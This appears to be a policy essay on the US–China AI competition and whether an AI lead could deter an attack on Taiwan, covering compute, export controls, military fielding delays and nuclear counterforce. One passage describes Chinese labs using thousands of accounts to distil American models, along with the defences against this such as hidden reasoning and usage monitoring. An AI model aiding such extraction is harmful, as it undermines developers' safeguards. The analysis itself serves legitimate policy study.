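The American lead in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Segal's figures for May 2025 give the United States 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. But his figures are older and cover whole countries, whereas IFP compared the leading laboratories.

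Chinese chips will not close this gap soon. By the specifications Tom's Hardware lists, about 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips would match the peak speed of one Nvidia Rubin chip at running models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps little while advanced chips and memory are the bottleneck. The American lead is vulnerable, however, because Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan.

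On adoption, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. These figures favour the United States, but they count only customers and sales, so they leave out uses such as a factory running a free Chinese model. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China did not clearly lead in the spread of AI or in any other area it examined. No comparable figure shows which country's armed forces use AI more.

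China clearly leads in manufacturing, making more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value, compared with about a sixth for the United States.

### How China keeps up

China would be further behind the United States if computing power alone determined the lead. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation closes about half of that gap.

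Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it to American models without permission. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers from its models. ChinaTalk puts the total at 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, and describes a later campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

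Sources also disagree about how much of the original model's performance a distilled model can inherit. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not reproduce the original's full performance and look comparable only on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

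American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But Chinese resellers still offer access through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning protects coding skills less well, because a customer who asks a model to fix a program can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on that record.

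Theft could close the gap faster. The weights of a trained model are files, so a country that copied them would catch up with that model at once, though it would still need chips to run it and skilled people to build the next one. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the chips and data centres the company uses to train AI models while he was working with Chinese firms. The case did not concern the models themselves, and there is no good public estimate of how many months theft has saved China.

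Some knowledge spreads without wrongdoing. Once one laboratory has shown that something works, others know it is worth funding. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Researchers can also take ideas with them when they change jobs, but few seem to be leaving for China. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

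### Chip sales and export controls

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power adds 13 months to the American lead. That advantage is four doublings, so if each counts equally, each adds a little over three months. Chip sales that doubled China's computing power would shorten the lead by about that much, and controls that halved China's computing power would lengthen it by about the same amount. These effects would take time to appear, because companies have to install the chips and train new models on them.

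American policy on chip sales to China has both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule's text limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

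Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's AI chips too, because it wants to depend less on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval. Some of the American lead in computing power therefore depends on a decision that Beijing could reverse.

On 16 November the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that would give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The president of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.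 Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had already delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

Enforcement of US chip export controls has been incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. A study described in The Indian Express found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Nvidia hardware.

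If the controls worked and American companies also stopped China from learning from their models, the lead could grow much larger. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. That is an upper estimate for present conditions, since no policy will stop every idea from reaching China. Anthropic, which would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028.

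### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead would grow most dramatically if AI could improve AI. The country with the better model would use it to build the next one sooner, increasing its lead each time. Segal warns that systems capable of rapid self-improvement could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone else. The same mechanism might also widen the gap between the United States and China.

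American companies report that AI is already doing a good deal of their research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

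Cunningham and others (2026) found that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. For a loop to sustain itself, each gain in productivity would have to be at least as large as the one before. If AI made a laboratory 10 per cent more productive, the better model that resulted added 5 per cent, the next added 2.5, and the gains kept halving, they would level off at a total of about 20 per cent.

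The companies' figures are compatible with that finding, because they measure the share of work AI does, not how much faster research progresses. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of research time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. If China got no such help, a year at that pace would add about four months to the American lead. But Claude's work still takes time and supervision, and Chinese laboratories have capable coding models too, so the lead would probably grow by less.

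Faster progress can also widen the gap in ability between American and Chinese models even if China stays the same number of months behind. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best models' scores on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a six-month lead equaled about 3 points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, it equals 7.

### What a six-month lead is worth in the field

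A model does not deter anyone until armed forces can use it, and they need time to buy equipment, test it and train people. If the United States leads in models, its lead in fielded forces equals that lead plus China's fielding delay, minus its own. The difference between the two delays can therefore preserve the lead in models, cancel it or reverse it.

| American lead in models | American fielding delay | Chinese fielding delay | Who fields the capability first |
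|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36 months | 36 months | United States, by 6 months |
| 6 months | 36 months | 30 months | Neither |
| 6 months | 36 months | 24 months | China, by 6 months |
| 13 months | 36 months | 24 months | United States, by 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | United States, by 5 months |

If the United States kept a constant six-month lead in AI models and both militaries took three years to put new models to use, the United States would field each new capability six months before China. If China's military took only two years, it would field each one six months before the United States, despite always having worse models. Against that faster adoption, the 13-month lead that IFP attributes to computing power would put the United States only one month ahead.

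The last row is closer to the case of a cyber tool that a military unit can start using within months. When both delays are short, neither side can save much time by adopting faster, so most of the lead in models carries over into military use. A six-month lead in models therefore matters more for hacking than for ships or missiles.

The delays in the table are invented, and there is no good evidence that China's armed forces would adopt AI a year faster. But the calculation gives a partial answer to a question Qian asked people in Washington, which is how far ahead of China the United States needs to be. Nobody she asked had a clear answer. To field a capability first, the United States needs a lead in models longer than any time China saves by adopting faster. It would need a longer lead to deter China, because having a capability a few weeks before China does changes very little.

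### Whether China is racing for AGI

People who argue that the United States would have an advantage usually assume that China also wants transformative AI and is behind in developing it. In its study, CNAS considers four interpretations of what China is doing and suggests that the best description may be a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

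Chinese policy documents give mixed evidence about the country's AI priorities. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put much more weight on use. It set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

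Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in these documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has talked publicly about building superintelligence. The state may be content to let them try while it concentrates on adoption. Qian also warns against treating Chinese policy targets as achievements, and that warning applies to the target of 90 per cent adoption.

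If China is mainly competing on adoption, the United States is more likely to reach AGI first, but being first may be worth less. China could copy or download a slightly older model and put it to use sooner, as in the third row of the table. It could also gain influence abroad. *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article, reports a warning from Daniel Remler of CNAS that America could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world as cheap Chinese models become established.

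That strategy would be risky for Beijing if AI research did become self-sustaining. The model China planned to copy could be out of date before the copy was finished, and China could have too few chips to catch up. Until then, a country six months behind can reasonably concentrate on using AI well. But success in offices and factories would not show that its armed forces could use AI well too, because a navy has to know that a new model will work in combat, while a company can just try it for an afternoon.

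## Turning AI into fielded forces that could deter an attack on Taiwan

Even if an American company released a model that could identify Chinese landing ships in satellite and radar images better than any human analyst, a missile crew on a Japanese island could not use it for some time. The delay would depend mostly on factors other than the model.

Engineers first need pictures of the right ships at night, in rain, and next to decoys and the civilian ferries that China would also use to carry troops. They then have to connect the model to sensors and command networks, many of which hold secrets that people on other networks are not allowed to see. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials complained in an October 2026 memo of "dysfunction" caused by outdated rules for classifying information.

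Testers have to learn how often the model mistakes a ferry full of civilians for a troopship, and how well it copes with an enemy trying to fool it. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* called such testing very challenging for every kind of AI. Funding also takes time, because the Pentagon starts drawing up a budget about two years before it can spend the money. Meanwhile, crews have to train, commanders have to work out new ways of fighting, and factories have to build the missiles. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use.

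The first system of its kind takes much longer to field than later versions, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Step | First ship-finding system | New model in the same system |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Connecting it to sensors and command networks | 10 months | 2 weeks |
| Testing and approval | 8 months | 1 month |
| Training crews and changing tactics | 12 months | 1 month |
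| Total | 36 months | 3 months |

People who think AI will transform armed forces quickly tend to have the last column in mind. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from a Washington think tank, argues that a force able to change its software and tactics overnight will crush one that depends on a multi-year procurement cycle. That is plausible once the connections, approvals and trained crews exist, but software updates cannot supply those or replace missiles that have been fired.

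The Pentagon's Project Maven has moved both quickly and slowly. It began in April 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video, and American forces in the Middle East had a first version by the end of that year. Officials did not disclose until February 2024 that troops had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors to detect objects in real time, according to the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO.

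### Why some armed forces adopt faster than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the Royal Navy mostly wanted aircraft to scout for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies made carriers their main striking force and overtook the Royal Navy. Horowitz expected organisations to adapt more easily if they were young, spent money on experiments and did not define their purpose by a particular weapon.

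By that reasoning, a lead in AI models protects the leader less than a lead in carriers would. A copy of a model costs little to run compared with a warship, so the main barrier is reorganisation, which American technology companies cannot do for the Navy. A June 2025 paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argued that the Pentagon had no methodical effort to develop and adopt new operational concepts, partly because a new concept makes some existing weapons, and the professional communities around them, less important.

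In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that countries gain most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them across the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical skills across many industries and pulled ahead. Ding attributes much of this to the supply of ordinary engineers. He and Allan Dafoe also argue that electricity changed warfare broadly but only after a long delay, partly through its effects on civilian industry.

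If AI follows the same pattern, its military effects will depend on thousands of firms and technicians as much as on a few laboratories. The United States does not look especially strong by that measure. The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford's AI Index ranked it 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Singapore. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is also much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it.

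The best objection to both men is that AI can help install itself, unlike the electric motor and other earlier technologies. An AI agent can, for example, write the code that links two databases. The Pentagon is already testing agents on the paperwork it requires before new software can run on its networks, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Agents could greatly shorten the integration and approval steps. They would do less to speed up training, and still less to win over officers whose careers depend on weapons that AI makes obsolete.

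### What the Pentagon has fielded

In the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shorten the fielding delay by order. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He started seven projects, including one on new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons and one on AI agents for managing battles, and gave each six months to show something to its intended users. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and listed testing among the "blockers" to remove.

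Some of the obstacles are old. Hegseth told each part of the department to hand over a catalogue of its data within 30 days, but a May 2021 memorandum had already required them to keep such catalogues. Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the department historically under-deployed AI.

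The fastest growth since then has been in the number of people using AI. Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* that Michael said in May the department had about 1.5 million AI users, up from 80,000 a year earlier. By July the department's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI had planned to add ChatGPT to the portal that month, but officials announced the addition of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August. A million people drafting documents faster would make the department more efficient, and they may learn skills that matter later, but this is weak evidence that the United States could sink more ships.

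Drones are more relevant to Taiwan, and the Pentagon's record on them is worse. In August 2023 it promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. At the deadline, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. Its planners aim to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In November 2026 they still had to send the president a nominee for commander and settle the command's powers with Congress.

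The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI has not kept up with the department's ambitions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan remained unfinished in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Skipping tests can delay the point at which anyone relies on a system in a war, even if Hegseth might regard weaker oversight as removing an obstacle, because a commander who doesn't know how often the system fails will either use it timidly or trust it too much.

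Spending is a rough guide to how much priority the Pentagon gives AI. In October 2025 Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Rodriguez that AI took about 1 per cent of the defence budget. He therefore rejects the term "arms race" and describes an "adoption competition". His figure predates Hegseth's strategy, and any such figure depends on whether the software inside a missile counts as AI.

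### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon does not build its own frontier models, so it depends on companies that may set conditions. Anthropic was the first company to put such models on classified American networks, and it won a $200 million contract in July 2025. It did not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth's strategy required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. By the autumn its efforts to overturn the ban had brought mixed results, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece hostile to military AI.

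The government argues that an armed force cannot plan a war around a tool whose maker might forbid a lawful use of it. Anthropic could reply that the maker knows best where a model is unreliable, and that a weapon that fails in combat deters nobody. Both points count against relying on a single supplier. When the Pentagon removes a model, units have to connect another, test it and learn its faults, which adds to the fielding delay even if the replacement is just as good. The GenAI.mil portal now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and Hegseth told programme managers to buy systems whose parts they can swap. The Cipher Brief adds that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud under its Pentagon contract, so troops could lose them when an enemy cuts their connection.

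### China's armed forces

Chinese officers have much the same ambitions and complaints. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The articles concentrated on using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The RAND team found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of AI in teaching and simulated training. It found only concepts for faster combat decisions and cooperating drones, with no concrete applications or published results.

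Chinese researchers also complained about a shortage of real data, especially on underwater and air combat. They worried that officers did not understand AI well enough to question its advice. The PLA already used the phrase "five incapables" for officers' failings, which include trouble judging a situation and making operational decisions on their own. AI might compensate for some of these failings, or it might hide them until the network goes down and officers have to work without it.

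Journals are an imperfect guide to a secretive military, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and successful projects may go unpublished. China displayed uncrewed combat systems at its September 2025 parade, but that does not show whether they work together in combat. The Cipher Brief argues that Beijing can bring civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation. That would help with procurement but would not provide combat experience, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

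Hegseth claimed that the United States has an advantage in "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations. But most of that data comes from fighting insurgents, and neither country has data from a modern battle for an island. The public evidence therefore gives no good reason to assume that either country's fielding delay is much shorter than the other's. If the delays are similar, the United States would field each new capability only a few months before China.

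### What it takes to stop an invasion

An invading army has to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, then keep bringing food, fuel and ammunition across it. To defeat the invasion by denial, the defenders have to sink enough ships before the troops ashore can capture a working port or airfield.

The best-known public war game on this problem is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham designed for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The designers ran a Chinese invasion set in 2026 24 times, varying assumptions such as how soon the United States joined and whether Japan took part. In most runs China landed troops but could not supply them well enough to take the island, though Taiwan lost when it fought alone. The United States and Japan lost dozens of ships, usually including two American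 carriers, and hundreds of aircraft.

The designers concluded that success depended on four conditions. Taiwan's own army had to hold the line, American forces had to join quickly, Japan had to let them fight from bases on its territory, and the United States needed plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. In nearly every run, the United States used up its best anti-ship missiles within the first week. The game represented existing forces, so it does not estimate what transformative AI would add, but it does identify what AI would have to improve or replace.

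### Where AI would help in the strait

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (RAND, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resilience to cyberattack. These recommendations fit a defence of Taiwan fairly well, but China could also gain something in each of the four competitions.

The study predicts that AI will favour quantity over quality. It uses a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. If everyone in a battle can shoot at everyone else, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes 300 superb robotic fighters, each able to kill nine enemies for every one lost, facing 950 cheap ones. The superb force has a strength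 of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap force has 950², or 902,500. The cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a cheap robotic fighter would, so three robotic fighters would cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20.

The result depends heavily on Lanchester's assumption. If only a few aircraft can reach the fight at a time, strength is closer to quality multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared. The scores are then 2,700 and 950, and the superb force wins easily. Around Taiwan, distance and a shortage of runways would often limit aircraft in this way. China's factories and dominant drone industry also make it well suited to building large numbers. The defender benefits from having landing ships as targets, because China cannot replace them during a campaign of a few weeks.

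An article in War on the Rocks argues that increasing the number of forces often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose an invader can choose among 14 beaches, and one group of drones can close one beach. A defender with seven groups leaves the invader somewhere to land, but a defender with 14 can close every beach. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, thinks cheap drones favour defence by making an assault on territory prohibitively costly, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*.

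AI's largest contribution might be to finding ships. Suppose the defenders have 400 anti-ship missiles. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being aimed at a real transport and not a decoy, a 70 per cent chance that the target is still in the area the missile searches, and a 50 per cent chance of getting through and hitting. The defenders can expect 84 hits. If AI raised the first two figures to 90 per cent, they could expect 162. With only 200 missiles, however, they could expect 81 hits even with those improvements, slightly fewer than 400 missiles would achieve without them.

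China could use AI too. If better decoys cut the first figure from 90 to 50 per cent, 400 missiles would score 90 hits, erasing most of the gain. RAND researchers expect AI to help hiders more than many people assume, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) had suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app". RAND adds that no known method can always quickly solve the kind of problem posed by combining data from many sensors, though delivery companies get good answers to similar problems every day. Missing information is a firmer limit, because AI cannot analyse images that were never taken.

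Geography also helps the defenders. Missile launchers on Taiwan can stay under cover and move at night, while a landing fleet must eventually approach a beach. Decoys could make the defenders waste missiles in mid-strait but would be less useful in the last few kilometres before the beach.

RAND favours mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it, and expects neither a single AI general nor leaderless swarms. Local units know things that headquarters does not, even when both have better AI. China would try to cut Taiwan's communications immediately, so drones and missile crews that could carry on without orders would be valuable. A July 2025 study republished by The Republic of Agora found that small staffs working with AI produced workable options faster than large traditional staffs. If Chinese commanders are as poor at making decisions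 alone as the PLA fears, the United States has an advantage in mission command, though more because of its officers than its AI models.

RAND expects AI to help cyber defenders in the long run by removing faults from software before anyone installs it. In a war in the next few years, though, both countries would still be running old code, and current models are very good at breaking into networks. Cyber defence would still be a cheap way to help Taiwan, because it needs no new ships or missiles. But the AI that defends a network is also a target, and an intruder who took control of it could see everything it protects.

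### Taiwan's readiness

Even the most advanced AI model would be of limited use to a Taiwanese unit with poor communications and too few soldiers. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, examined nearly 50 articles on AI published since 2023 by Taiwan's military journals and a think tank linked to its defence ministry. Only about a third discussed Taiwan's own difficulties with AI. These described fragmented management, too little cloud computing, poor data, weak links with private companies and a shortage of trained people.

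Chao and Bresnick also note that Taiwan sensibly keeps its military networks apart to protect them from constant Chinese espionage, but that this isolation prevents the frequent updates and data sharing AI systems need. Taiwan has filled only about 80 per cent of its military posts. Its special defence budget of May 2026 paid for American weapons but cut programmes for domestic technology. They point out that AI reforms would strengthen Taiwan whether or not the United States came to help.

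China could blockade the island instead of invading it, and a defence that made invasion hopeless might make a blockade more attractive to Beijing. *Lights Out?* (2025), by the same CSIS designers, describes 26 games of a blockade. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from natural gas, which would run out in less than two weeks without imports. AI could plan convoys and ration power, but it would not supply more gas.

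### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine has shown that cheap uncrewed weapons can take away much of a stronger enemy's advantage. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total and damaged or sank warships worth hundreds of millions. On land, drones make it hard for either army to gather unseen for an assault, which helps explain why the front moves so little. A fleet invading Taiwan would also have to gather before it attacked.

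Most of the drone war in Ukraine owes little to advanced AI. Scharre noted in a 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that most drones there have a human pilot and depend on a radio link. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres when jamming breaks the link. This autonomy is narrow and cheap, and China can copy it. Russia has also adapted, and now attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of its own long-range drones.

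Taiwan's defence would differ from Ukraine's in important ways. The small drones that dominate the Ukrainian front typically fly 10 or 20 kilometres, far enough to reach ships near a beach but not in the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Ukraine receives weapons overland from Poland, whereas Taiwan might have to fight with the weapons it had on the first day. Russia had a modest fleet in the Black Sea, and Turkey kept it from sending more warships by closing the straits into that sea. China would have far more ships, close to home and protected by its own aircraft and missiles.

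The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 suggests that the United States could run short of missile interceptors in a war with China. By Israeli counts, Iran launched about 1,000 drones and 550 ballistic missiles in twelve days. The drones had to fly for hours through well-defended airspace, and almost none got through. Israel, with much better technology, controlled the sky over western Iran within days. But the United States reportedly fired at least 100 of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, to protect Israel. It was buying about 12 a year, so replacing them at that rate would take more than eight years. China has many more missiles than Iran, and they could reach American bases in Japan.

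In the 2026 war, Iran also stopped most commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing the country. That is only somewhat encouraging for a weaker defender beside a narrow sea, because tanker owners can refuse to sail when insurance becomes too expensive, but Chinese landing ships would be under orders to keep going.

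## Whether AI could defeat China's nuclear retaliation

Sinking an invasion fleet would not destroy China's nuclear missiles. If Beijing faced defeat in the Taiwan Strait, it could still threaten Los Angeles, and Washington would have to weigh that threat before pressing its advantage. Some writers think AI could remove this limit too, by letting the United States destroy or intercept nearly everything China could fire back. Strategists use the word counterforce for attacks on an adversary's weapons, above all its nuclear forces. A counterforce strike that prevented meaningful retaliation would amount to nuclear primacy.

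### The argument before AI

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case for American primacy in *The End of MAD?* (2006), without relying on AI. They modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. China's arsenal looked even easier to destroy, because China then had 18 missiles that could reach the continental United States, all kept at fixed sites, unfuelled and with their warheads in storage.

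In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy and sensors were undoing the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and hiding them. They estimated that one warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. If failures were independent, at 80 per cent two warheads would both fail 4 per cent of the time and three would all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which cause far less fallout.

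Both papers depend on unclassified models. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale calls several of the 2006 paper's assumptions optimistic, despite thinking AI could make such a strike feasible. Most of China's present force did not exist when Lieber and Press wrote, which is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to China.

### What China has now

China had roughly 290 warheads in 2019, and only a minority of them could have hit the American mainland, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has about 620. The breakdown below comes from the table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026). ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles.

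| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| New silos for solid-fuel ICBMs | 320 | 150 |
| Silos for liquid-fuel ICBMs | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile ICBMs | 132 | 188 |
| Submarine missiles | 72, on six submarines | 72 |
| Regional missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |

Another 19 or so warheads are for launchers that China has not yet finished.

The table overstates what China could fire at short notice, because China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Perhaps 34 were on launchers in January 2026, though Kristensen and colleagues consider that number very uncertain. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the 320 new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not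 work properly. China describes its normal readiness as "moderate". The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would raise it under a nuclear threat.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates China added only about 20 in 2025. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Pentagon has not repeated its projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 since 2022. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's count in 2020 was in the low 200s. According to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*,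 the Defense Intelligence Agency now expects China to go from about 400 ICBMs to as many as 700 by 2035.

Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever country they saw as their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once they believed they could hit back at Soviet cities, they stopped expanding the force and producing material for warheads. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they worried that its counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave their small force unable to retaliate. Zhang concludes that the eventual size of the build-up depends heavily on what the United States builds. If he is right, an American attempt at primacy in the 2030s would face a larger Chinese force than today's, partly because China would expand its force in response to the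 attempt.

### Why everything has to work together

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do at the same time. It would have to keep the defender from launching on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and intercept whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Here Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press, and suggests that accurate, low-yield warheads could keep deaths in the tens of thousands instead of the millions.

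Silos don't move, so destroying them depends mostly on having enough warheads. Sending three at each of the 343 silos in the table would take 1,029 of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States has deployed, and the United States would want to keep many of the rest to deter Russia. Some of the silos may be empty, but an attacker who could not tell which would have to hit them all.

Mobile weapons are harder to destroy. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 132 mobile launchers, independently, its chance of destroying them all would be only 27 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of six submarines, its chance of sinking all six would be 53 per cent. Its chance of doing both would be only 14 per cent. One surviving submarine could fire 12 missiles.

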